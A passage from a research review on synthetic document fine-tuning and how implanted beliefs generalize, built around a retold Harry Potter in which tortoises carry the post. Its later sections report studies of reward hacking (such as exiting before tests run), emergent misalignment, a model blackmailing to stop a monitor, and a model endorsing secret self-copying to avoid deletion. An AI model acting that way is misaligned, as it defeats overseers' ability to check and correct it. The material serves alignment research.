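The marking prevented only about 4 points of a 90-point rise. The model could evidently understand the warnings, because it mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt. Adding a warning immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't solve the problem either. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a smaller Qwen model showed the same effect.

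The experiment most relevant to a retold novel replaced the warnings with other labels, including one that described the claim as fictional and one that gave it a 3% chance of being true. The smaller Qwen model's belief in the claims rose from 12.0% to more than 97% with every label tested. This is direct evidence about labelling something as fiction, but not about familiar fiction, because most of the claims concerned real people and places and the model had no known story to attach them to.

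Two other changes did help. Adding explicit corrections, which named Noah Lyles as the real winner, lowered the belief rate to 39.9%. Putting the negation inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked much better. The researchers tried this with two claims, and belief was 0% for one and 7% for the other.

The 7% came from the claim that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, works as a dentist. After training on documents that denied this, the model also denied it in open answers, but still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill the gap in a sentence about him. Training on text where his name often appeared beside the word had apparently linked the two. When the researchers excluded the dental words from the training loss, the rate fell to 1.6%.

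For the tortoise corpus, this suggests naming the version in the same sentence as the fact, for example "In the retelling, tortoises carry the post." A notice at the top of the page would probably help little. The comparison is loose, though, because the sentences that worked denied a claim, while this one says the claim is true in a particular book. The dentist result also suggests that, when describing the original novels, "Owls carry the post in the original" is safer than "Tortoises don't carry the post in the original", which mentions tortoises together with the wrong book.

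### Why the marking is lost

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model is unable to learn that a claim marked as false is false, or only tends not to. They trained a model on documents full of warnings about the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015, together with answers to 150 questions that kept it from asserting the eruption. The model learned to treat the claim as false. It also predicted unseen documents of the same kind as well as a model trained without the questions did, with both models' loss falling from 2.00 before training to 1.12. When the researchers then removed the questions and continued training on the documents alone, the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose.

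A model can therefore fit the marked documents well without accepting the claim, but further training moves it away from that solution. The researchers attribute this to an *inductive bias* towards treating the claim as true. An inductive bias is a tendency of training to favour one solution among several that fit the data equally well. The researchers leave the origin of this bias for later work.

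Part of the cause may be the mix of training text. Suppose a fraction q of the sentences about wizards' post come from the original novels and the rest from the retelling. A model that takes no account of the version does best by predicting "owl" with probability q and "tortoise" otherwise. Its average loss on that word is

L = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

A model that takes the version into account can bring this loss close to zero. With natural logarithms, the difference is 0.69 if half the sentences come from the original, but only 0.06 if 1% do. If the training text contains only the retelling, there is no difference, so training doesn't reward the model for learning which book a sentence belongs to. By this reasoning, the corpus should include plenty of passages from the original, clearly labelled as such. The calculation shows when training would penalise the simpler solution, but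 it doesn't explain why a model should prefer that solution when both fit.

The *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, also seems to matter. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model to act on a false fact only when a tag in its prompt contained that fact. The model learned to act on facts in the tag at all three learning rates they tried, but at the two higher rates it also came to believe the facts when the tag was missing. This was also a serious problem when they trained on documents alone, so they added ordinary requests with no relevant fact in the tag and used the original model's answers as targets. A researcher could do the same for the tortoises by adding questions about the original novels and about real animals, with the answers the model gave before training.

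Too much context can also stop the model from learning the change. In a short experiment left out of their paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message before each document and excluded that paragraph from the training loss. This kept the model from believing the claim at all. Presumably the paragraph left little for the weights to learn, as when Park and colleagues put the news at the start of each training conversation. In the tortoise test, such a paragraph might preserve the model's knowledge of the original novels only because the model never learns the retelling.

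### Why models still know that Hogwarts is fictional

Models don't treat the Harry Potter novels as history, as they should if they never learned that a text was fiction. This is a serious objection to applying the results to novels. Mayne and colleagues reply that pre-training text includes many documents that coherently describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films, so a model doesn't have to rely on labels. In another informal run, they mixed documents that asserted a claim with an equal number that denied it, with the denial in the same sentence as the claim. They recall that belief in the more egregious claims ended near zero. Clear statements elsewhere in the training text can evidently outweigh the documents that treat a claim as true.

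A model may also attribute new claims to a story it already knows. One of the researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents claiming that a magnitude 9 earthquake destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about that year, the model often recalled the earthquake in its reasoning but dismissed it as fiction, for example as the plot of the film *San Andreas*. The researcher later suspected that the learning rate had been too low, so this is weak evidence. Still, if a model can attribute an earthquake to a disaster film unprompted, it should have little trouble attributing a letter for Harry Potter to a fantasy novel.

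In the tortoise test, the retelling is therefore probably more likely to overwrite what the model knows about the original story than to change what it believes about real Britain. The words "Hogwarts" and "Harry" already mark the tortoises as fictional, so the second failure seems fairly unlikely. The retelling is harder to tell apart from the original because they have the same characters, castle and genre. Often the only difference is a phrase such as "in this version", which resembles the labels that made so little difference in *Negation Neglect*. Questions about real tortoises wouldn't detect that the model's knowledge of the original had been overwritten, and neither would asking it whether Harry Potter is fiction.

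### Real, fictional and invented things

Training on false facts can also affect what a model treats as real in general. To measure this, Sutradhar and Roger gave Qwen3-8B prompts such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible next words. For an entity e, the model's probability that it is real is

p(e) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

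The researchers averaged p over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. *Reality separation* is the average p for 24 real entities minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the model doesn't distinguish the two groups. Each fictional entity had a real counterpart of the same type. One set used famous fictional entities, such as Hogwarts (paired with Eton College). The other used entities the researchers had invented, such as the mineral orrenite (paired with olivine) and the Ondari River (paired with the Irrawaddy).

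| Fictional entities | Model | p, real | p, fictional | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous | SDF on one false fact | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Famous | Trained to use facts in a tag | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| Invented | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented | SDF on one false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Invented | Trained to use facts in a tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

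The SDF rows are averages over 25 models, each trained on documents about a single false fact. These models still classified famous fiction as fictional and real things as real, but they gave invented things a 34% chance of being real, up from less than 1%. This is probably because training on thousands of documents that confidently stated falsehoods made them more likely to treat an unfamiliar name as real. The increase was much smaller in the model trained to take its facts from a tag, perhaps because its training also included true facts and ordinary requests.

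The measurements for Hogwarts and other famous places cover familiar fiction directly, although the training did not alter those stories. They suggest that a fine-tuned model is more likely to apply what it learned about the vennick, the invented burrowing animal, to the real world than what it learned about the tortoise. If asked about mammals native to Scotland, the model might list the vennick along with the mole and the hedgehog. Training on a control corpus that never mentions vennicks would show whether any synthetic documents make the model equally likely to treat the animal as real.

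This measurement would miss most failures in the tortoise test, however. Tortoises are real and Hogwarts is fictional, both before and after training. The researcher needs to ask about the same statement in each world. Let s be "tortoises carry the post", and let p(s | w) be the probability that the model accepts it when the question clearly concerns world w. Two differences are then useful:

canon separation = p(s | retelling) − p(s | original)

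reality separation = p(s | retelling) − p(s | actual world)

Suppose a fine-tuned model accepts the statement with probability 0.90 for the retelling, 0.60 for the original novels and 0.02 for the actual world. The reality separation (retelling minus actual world) is high, at 0.88, but the canon separation (retelling minus original novels) is only 0.30, so the model largely applies the change to the original novels too. Both separations are small if the model never learned about the tortoises, so the researcher should also report all three probabilities.

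### A style that carries its own claims

A model may use the new facts only when it writes like its training text. De Bernardis (2026) measured style and content separately in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, the full study behind the LessWrong post on heliocentrism. De Bernardis fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on astronomy from before Copernicus, including Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, after filtering out references to the Earth's motion. The model then completed 112 unfinished sentences written in old-fashioned prose, five times each. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each completion was *geocentric*, with the Earth at the centre, or *heliocentric*, with the Earth in motion, and whether it explained things in a premodern way, for example with celestial spheres.

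Geocentric claims hardly ever occurred outside the premodern style, so their overall rate is approximately a product:

P(geocentric) ≈ P(premodern) × P(geocentric | premodern)

| Model | P(premodern) | P(geocentric \| premodern) | Product | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.309 | 0.243 | 0.075 | 0.082 |
| After 500 steps | 0.645 | 0.227 | 0.146 | 0.146 |
| After 1,000 steps | 0.654 | 0.235 | 0.154 | 0.159 |

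Changing one factor at a time confirms that the greater frequency of the premodern style accounts for the rise reported in the post. If only that frequency had changed, the final rate would have been 0.654 × 0.243, or about 0.159. If only the claims within that style had changed, it would have been 0.309 × 0.235, or about 0.073, slightly lower than at the start.

The starting figure is a little uncertain because the paper also gives the original model's premodern rate as 35.2%, which would make the first product 0.086. The conclusion holds with either rate. It also held in a second round of judging with stricter definitions, in which the geocentric share of premodern completions was 32% before training and 33% after.

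Heliocentric claims did become rarer within the premodern style, though, falling from 12.7% of completions to 2.2%. Most of the completions that replaced them took no clear position, so the model contradicted its training texts less often but did not repeat their conclusion more often. When it wrote in a modern style, it was heliocentric about two thirds of the time both before and after training, which is weak evidence that the training didn't change its claims about the real world. But every prompt was in old-fashioned prose, so the study can't show how the model would have answered a plain question about the solar system.

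The original model could already write as a medieval astronomer, so fine-tuning only had to bring out that style more often. It has presumably never read about post tortoises, so a retelling has to teach the content as well. For the tortoises, the calculation also needs the term that was negligible in the cosmology study:

P(tortoise) = P(tortoise | retelling's style) × P(retelling's style) + P(tortoise | other style) × P(other style)

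An overall score can hide whether a model's change depends on the style it writes in. Suppose a researcher asks for 100 scenes from the retelling without specifying a style. One model writes 60 of them in the retelling's prose style and puts tortoises in 90% of those, but in only 5% of the other 40, for a total of 56 scenes. Another model might also put tortoises in 56 scenes, but at the same rate in every style. The researcher can tell the two apart by asking for the same scene as a newspaper report, a limerick and a letter from a bored pupil, and scoring each separately.

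### Truth in a story and truth in the world

A truth probe may not show whether the changed story has leaked into the model's beliefs about reality, because many models represent truth in a story much like truth about the world. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained linear probes on five kinds of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, ethical and fictional. One true fictional statement was "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any of the five kinds also worked well on the others. After removing the directions that all five kinds shared, the researchers could still find directions that worked for one kind but did little better than chance on the rest.

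This evidence concerns familiar fiction, though the stories were unaltered. It means that an ordinary truth probe could classify "tortoises carry the post" as true because the model has correctly learned a fact about a book. The researcher would need another probe, trained to distinguish statements that are true only in a story from statements that are true in the actual world. If the fictional training examples all mention wizards or hobbits, this probe may learn only to recognise those words. It would then classify any sentence about Hogwarts as fiction, whether or not the model had also come to treat tortoises as carrying the post in the actual world.

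The context in which a model reads a claim also affects how it represents the claim. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and found a direction in its activations that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. They then put a scripted conversation in the prompt, in which the model appeared to describe the spiritual power of chakras and finally declared itself a god. This reversed the separation for questions about chakras, so that false answers fell on the factual side, but left it roughly the same for general science questions.

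Stories changed the model's representations much less than the conversations did. After the model had seemingly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its representation of the relevant facts hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model also named Gemma produced a somewhat larger change. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the representations switched back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing whichever role it had in the text.

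There were only two stories, and they were in the prompt rather than the training text. If the difference carries over to fine-tuning, a tortoise corpus made of stories should be less likely to make the model treat the tortoise post as real than one made of conversations in which an assistant earnestly explains it. The researcher should also ask each question about the real world in a new conversation, because after several turns about Hogwarts, a wrong answer might come from those turns instead of from training.

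### When an implanted belief is a role

Slocum and colleagues showed that SDF does more than teach a model to pretend on request, but the model may still store an implanted belief as the view of a character it plays. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a similar problem with prompts, which is that it is often unclear whether a prompt has led a model to lie or has changed what it believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found, using characters from the past, that how well a model plays a role is also a poor guide to whether it believes what it says in that role.

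For each of 15 characters, such as Charles Darwin, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers written in character. The model adopted the right identity 98% of the time. The researchers then used a truth probe to score false claims that people of the period believed, such as the claim that a substance called the aether transmits light. On the probe's scale, false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning raised the score of these claims by only 0.05. When someone challenged such a claim, the model defended it 14% of the time.

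A more thorough method trained the model first to prefer answers that matched a written account of the character's outlook, then on self-descriptions written in character. This raised the probe score by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. Training can therefore move a model partway from playing a character to accepting the character's beliefs. Fictional characters such as Gandalf served only as additional controls in this study, so applying its main results to fiction relies on analogy.

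A research note, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, tested more directly whether a model can treat an implanted belief as part of a role. It used SDF to teach Qwen3-32B that "Qwen3" holds a false belief, such as one about which substances a particular enzyme needs. Each belief had about 20,000 documents, which also made clear that the belief was wrong. The fine-tuned model gave the false answer more often when its system prompt named it as Qwen than when the prompt called it Claude or was missing, and most often when it was told to role-play Qwen. The model seems to have stored the error as Qwen3's opinion and repeated it when playing Qwen.

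The effect was moderate and didn't always appear. The model adopted harmful errors, such as a false claim about when a toxic gas can form, much less than harmless ones. It repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space about as often under the name Claude as under the name Qwen. When it could reason in writing before answering, the false answers took more than 3,000 training steps to reach the level they otherwise reached within 500. The note treats these results as largely negative, because a model that only predicted its own character should have adopted the errors more readily. The name in the system prompt may also have worked as an instruction to imitate Qwen.

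This result is somewhat encouraging for a retold novel. "Qwen3 believes X" resembles "in the retelling, X" because both attribute a claim to a source without endorsing it. The model could learn what "Qwen3 believes" from documents and still mostly keep to the truth under other names. The labels in *Negation Neglect* worked less well, perhaps because the documents there presented the false claim as fact between two warnings, while these documents were about the mistaken belief itself.

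The narrator of the retelling is also a role, and should believe in the tortoises, but the model has to be able to use the change outside that role. The researcher could use system prompts that cast the model as the narrator, as a librarian who compares editions, and as a biology teacher. The narrator should have a tortoise bring the letter, and the biology teacher should deny that tortoises carry post. The librarian's answer is the most informative because it has to place owls in the original and tortoises in the retelling. If the librarian says that both editions have owls, the model has learned the change only as part of the narrator's role. If the librarian says that both have tortoises, the retelling has overwritten what the model knew about the original.

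## How the changed world affects what the model learns next

A researcher can also train the altered model again on a small new task and see how it generalizes where the new examples leave the answer open. If the model has integrated the change from owls to tortoises carrying the post, it should extend a new fact about letters to other things that travel by road, whereas after a surface edit it should extend the fact as though owls still carried the letters. No published experiment appears to have done this with a familiar story. The closest ones use invented characters and an invented trading world, and the other results below apply to fiction only by analogy.

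### Good predictions from the wrong world

Many rules can fit a small set of examples, so how a model extrapolates depends on its inductive bias. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this to build a test for world models called the *inductive bias probe*. The researcher fine-tunes copies of a model on many small artificial datasets, in which each answer depends only on the true state of the world, and then compares how the copies answer new inputs.

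With yes-or-no answers, the probe gives two scores. If m(x) is a fine-tuned copy's answer to input x, then

respecting states = P(m(x) = m(x′)) when x and x′ are in the same state

distinguishing states = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)) when they are in different states

A model that answers yes to everything gets a perfect first score and a second score of zero, so a good result requires both.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r². When they searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was

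F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses and distances recovered Newton's law every time.

The results for Othello were also poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for distinguishing them. A transformer not trained on games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same small tasks. The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Researchers had already decoded the board from the activations of similar networks, so a model can apparently represent a state without relying on it when it learns something new. A model trained on the tortoise corpus might also treat tortoise and owl deliveries alike wherever the next words would be the same, as in "Harry unfolded the letter".

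Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the planetary failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, the network had no information about which tokens stood for neighbouring positions, and a linear probe on the finished model recovered the coordinates only roughly (R² of about 0.86). A transformer did learn Newtonian forces once Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training data and limited the model to the most recent positions. With a longer history, it fitted ellipses to the orbits instead. A poor result on the tortoise test could similarly be due to the corpus or the training method, so the researcher should vary both before attributing the result to the model.

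### One new fact about a letter

*On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models* (2021) proposed an early version of this test for language models, in which a model learns that robins can "queem" and is then asked whether canaries can. Because the word is meaningless, the answer depends on which animals the model treats as alike.

For the tortoise post, the researcher could fine-tune the model on a few dozen sentences stating that Harry's letter from London arrived with a "drim" on it, without mentioning any animal. The test questions would then concern two parcels, one that came by cart and one that came by broomstick. If owls brought the letter, it has more in common with the broomstick parcel, because both came by air. If a tortoise brought it, it has more in common with the cart parcel. The score is

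A = log p(drim | cart) − log p(drim | broomstick)

The probabilities below are invented. The control model has learned from a matching corpus in which owls still carry the post.

| Model | p(drim), cart | p(drim), broomstick | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2% | 6% | −1.10 |
| Surface edit | 2% | 5% | −0.92 |
| Integration | 6% | 2% | 1.10 |

The researcher should compare the result with the control model's rather than with zero, because the word "drim" might suit carts for reasons unrelated to the post. The researcher should also repeat the test with other made-up words and ask about Hermione's letter from home. If the model doesn't extend the drim even to another letter, it has memorised one sentence, and the comparison of parcels means little.

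Language models can extend new facts in this way. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) trained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with sentences about eight invented things. Some of these things shared more properties than others, which put them in categories that the text never named. When the models learned a new property of one thing, they extended it more to the other member of its category than to things outside the category. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the text.

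Sobotka and colleagues then retrained the models on text that put the same things into different categories, which is closer to replacing the owls. The models gradually lost the old grouping, but they learned the new one less well than models that had never learned the old one. Larger models also extended new properties less than smaller ones did after the same amount of training, perhaps because they memorised the separate facts faster. A large model might therefore learn about the drim on Harry's letter without extending what it learned to anything else.

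A model that has integrated the tortoises could still fail, because a model can learn something new without using the map it uses to answer questions, as Park's work with invented cities showed. The researcher should first check that the original model extends a new fact about letters carried by owls to other things that fly. If it doesn't, the test can't distinguish a surface edit from integration.

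### Documents about reward hacking

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used a second stage of training to test how deep an implanted belief went. The study focused on *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making its program exit before any test can run. Models that learn to do this can start behaving harmfully in unrelated situations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Describing the hacking as acceptable in a prompt during training can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tested whether documents the model had trained on beforehand could do the same.

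They used SDF to train Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. On tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the trained model supported this view much more often than the original did, even in debate, and it judged its own hacks more favourably. They then trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, where it had to hack to score highly.

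The documents did not prevent the harm. Averaged over ten measures of misalignment, the models that had read them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 after learning to hack, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not. Part of this gap existed before the second stage. The documents alone had raised the score from about 0 to about 0.9 in one scenario, where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Without that scenario, the average scores were:

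| Model | Before learning to hack | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Learning to hack therefore did about four times as much damage to the model trained on the reassuring documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents, which were meant to break the association between hacking and misbehaviour, strengthened it instead.

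A second corpus had the intended effect. Its roughly 19,000 documents claimed that AI systems that exploit loopholes also tend to judge actions by their consequences, an association that was weak or absent in the original model. The documents alone and the hacking practice alone each changed the model's ethical reasoning little, but after both, it gave consequence-based reasons significantly more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF, at the scale they tested, can add a new association that influences later learning but can't override a comparably deep one from pre-training.

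That conclusion rests on one model and one set of coding problems. The two corpora also differed in purpose as well as in the novelty of their claims, since one was meant to stop a behaviour from spreading and the other to make one spread. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that the contrast between new and existing associations simplifies several factors, including how strong the earlier association was.

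### What this predicts for the creatures

If the contrast holds for stories, later learning should follow the vennick's described traits fairly well, because the model has no earlier associations with the animal. It should follow the flightless owls' traits least well. A model might say that post owls walk but still extend the drim to the broomstick parcel, because it associates owls so strongly with flight. The tortoises probably fall in between. It helps that the model already knows they are slow, but it has to override its association between wizards' letters and owls. Known animals seemed to work better than invented ones in the hidden-city experiment, but there the model had no old answer to replace.

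The vennick also has to displace the owls, so the wording of the second-stage examples matters for all the creatures. "In the retelling, Harry's letter had a drim on it" refers to a book the model first saw in fine-tuning, and the association between that book's post and tortoises is new. Without "In the retelling", the sentence could equally come from the original novels, so the association with tortoises has to compete with the older one with owls. A model that passes only with the first wording has learned about the retelling without changing its default picture of Hogwarts, which is acceptable if the model is supposed to keep both versions.

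Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence from invented characters in *Behavioral Couplings*. They wrote 1,000 documents about each of three characters, each with two distinctive behaviours. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. A model trained on the documents showed neither behaviour. After further training only on duck-like explanations of science, it also began telling users to let their friendships drift away. Across the three characters and two models, the second behaviour appeared in 23–93% of answers, but never in models that hadn't been trained on the documents. When Hahm and colleagues taught a different first behaviour, such as explaining science like a teacher, the second appeared in at most 10% of answers.

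For one character, this selectivity was partly in the text already. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees, and the instructions for writing documents about Acaciawl included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. Another result is harder to explain as recall. Hahm and colleagues added documents about a new character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After duck-style training, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers to questions about whisky, although no document mentioned the duck style and whisky together.

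This supports the prediction for the vennick, with some reservations. The model adopted the characters' behaviour as its own, whereas the vennick test concerns facts about an animal in a story. Ducky also had no earlier version for the model to unlearn.

### How easily the old world returns

Second-stage training can also test how firmly a change holds. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a trading world in which a dispatcher assigns crews to voyages. One model read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another read about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. Both then trained on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the charter and the price favoured the same crew. The documents determined what each model learned from these ambiguous examples. In test cases where the charter and the price favoured different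 crews, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite choice. The first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. But the first model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so questions about its views would not have revealed the reversal.

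A similar test for the tortoises could use letters from Hogsmeade, the village near the school, which might arrive the next day by either animal. After training on many such deliveries, the model should still predict that a letter from London takes weeks. The researcher could then change 2% of the examples to London letters that arrive overnight. A model that starts to predict fast post isn't necessarily wrong, since a human reader would also revise their view. The explanation in its output is what matters. If the letters now come by enchanted tortoise, the model has kept the changed world and added to it, whereas letters dropping from the ceiling again would mean it has returned to the old one.

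Baines and colleagues also altered something familiar, the programming language Python. They wrote documents about a fictional version called "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They then gave the models worked examples of four of its rules. The models followed those rules more often but became less likely to follow four others that only the documents had covered. Later teaching can therefore weaken the parts of a change that it doesn't use, so after teaching the model about the drim, the researcher should repeat the original questions about windows and late letters.

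### Old bird names and the moral status of AI

A much smaller dataset can have much wider effects. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it answered requests to name a bird with 19th-century names that are no longer used. In other conversations, the model then responded as if it were still the 19th century. It gave 38 as the number of US states and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

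Betley and colleagues explain this by comparing two things the model could have learned. The broad one is to answer everything as if it were the 19th century, and the narrow one is to do so only when naming birds. By Bayes' rule,

P(broad | data) / P(narrow | data) = [P(data | broad) / P(data | narrow)] × [P(broad) / P(narrow)]

Both predict the training answers equally well, so the first ratio on the right is 1 and the second determines the outcome. Pre-training text contains many speakers from the 19th century, but presumably none who sound that way only when discussing birds. Betley and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact and don't claim it can predict the effects of fine-tuning on other datasets.

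If they are right, the bird names worked because the model had already learned a detailed picture of the 19th century. It has no such picture of a Hogwarts with tortoise post until it is trained on the corpus. As another test, the researcher could train the model on the corpus, then on a minor detail of the retelling, such as that pupils buy lettuce before they write home, and then ask for Hogwarts scenes without specifying the version. If slow letters and tortoises become more common in scenes without any lettuce, training on one detail has made the model use the rest of the changed world again. The same training on lettuce should have much less effect on a model that was never trained on the corpus.

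An implanted fact can also affect a model's answers strongly in some contexts and hardly at all in others. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher used SDF to teach Qwen3-32B that a scientific consortium had recognised certain "long-horizon" AI systems as moral persons in 2027. The model did well on most of Slocum and colleagues' measures of belief. On 50 questions about an AI that had stolen money from its user, the share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38%, though putting the universe context in the prompt had a larger effect. In conversations about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person and approved of secretly copying itself to avoid deletion, although the consortium's finding was about other systems.

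In five other scenarios, including one about deleting the memory of a long-running AI system, the model behaved much as it had before. A sixth was hard to interpret because the model began inventing the results of software tools. Each scenario involved only four or five conversations per model, so the experiment could have missed modest effects. One exchange suggests that the fact spread unevenly because its effect depended on wording from the training documents. When a user wanted to delete an annoying language model, Qwen raised no moral objection until the user called it a "long-horizon agent", a phrase from those documents. The word "post" could have the same effect in the tortoise test, so some scenes should describe a letter arriving without using that word.

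### Whether these results conflict

Pre-training may explain why 208 bird names could make a model behave as if it were in another century, while 56,000 documents couldn't stop reward hacking from causing wider harm and even made that harm worse. The bird names fitted a world the model had already learned, but the documents opposed an association it had already learned. In the experiments with invented characters and consequence-based ethics, the documents added something that later training brought out.

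The experiment on moral status fits this account less well, because its fact was largely new and still had little effect in most scenarios. It had no second stage, though, so it measured only where the model applied the fact. The fact might still have changed what the model learned from later examples about AI systems.

The form of the training may matter too. The bird-name experiment trained the model on its own answers, while SDF trains it on documents. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compared the two kinds of training. Documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's answers to direct questions but not its behaviour in other tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did change behaviour in a separate task that measured gender bias. The documents and conversations also covered different subjects, so the comparison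 is only suggestive, but it is a reason to try teaching the same new fact about the tortoises once as a document and once as an answer.

Each of these tests needs a control model that goes through the same second stage. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that one round of fine-tuning can make the next round generalise more broadly, even when the two rounds target different behaviours. Training on any large corpus, with or without tortoises, might therefore make the drim spread further. This is another reason to use the corpus with owls for comparison.

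What a model learns from fine-tuning also depends on its starting point. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to versions of a model saved at different points in pre-training. Some became more misaligned and others slightly less so. A researcher should therefore repeat the tortoise test on several models and run each second stage several times. Jose and Stastny compared four runs with five. Nine runs can be divided into groups of those sizes in 126 ways, so their test's smallest possible p-value was 1/126, or about 0.008. With three runs of each model, the smallest possible p-value from a two-sided version of the same test would be 0.1, however large the difference between the models.
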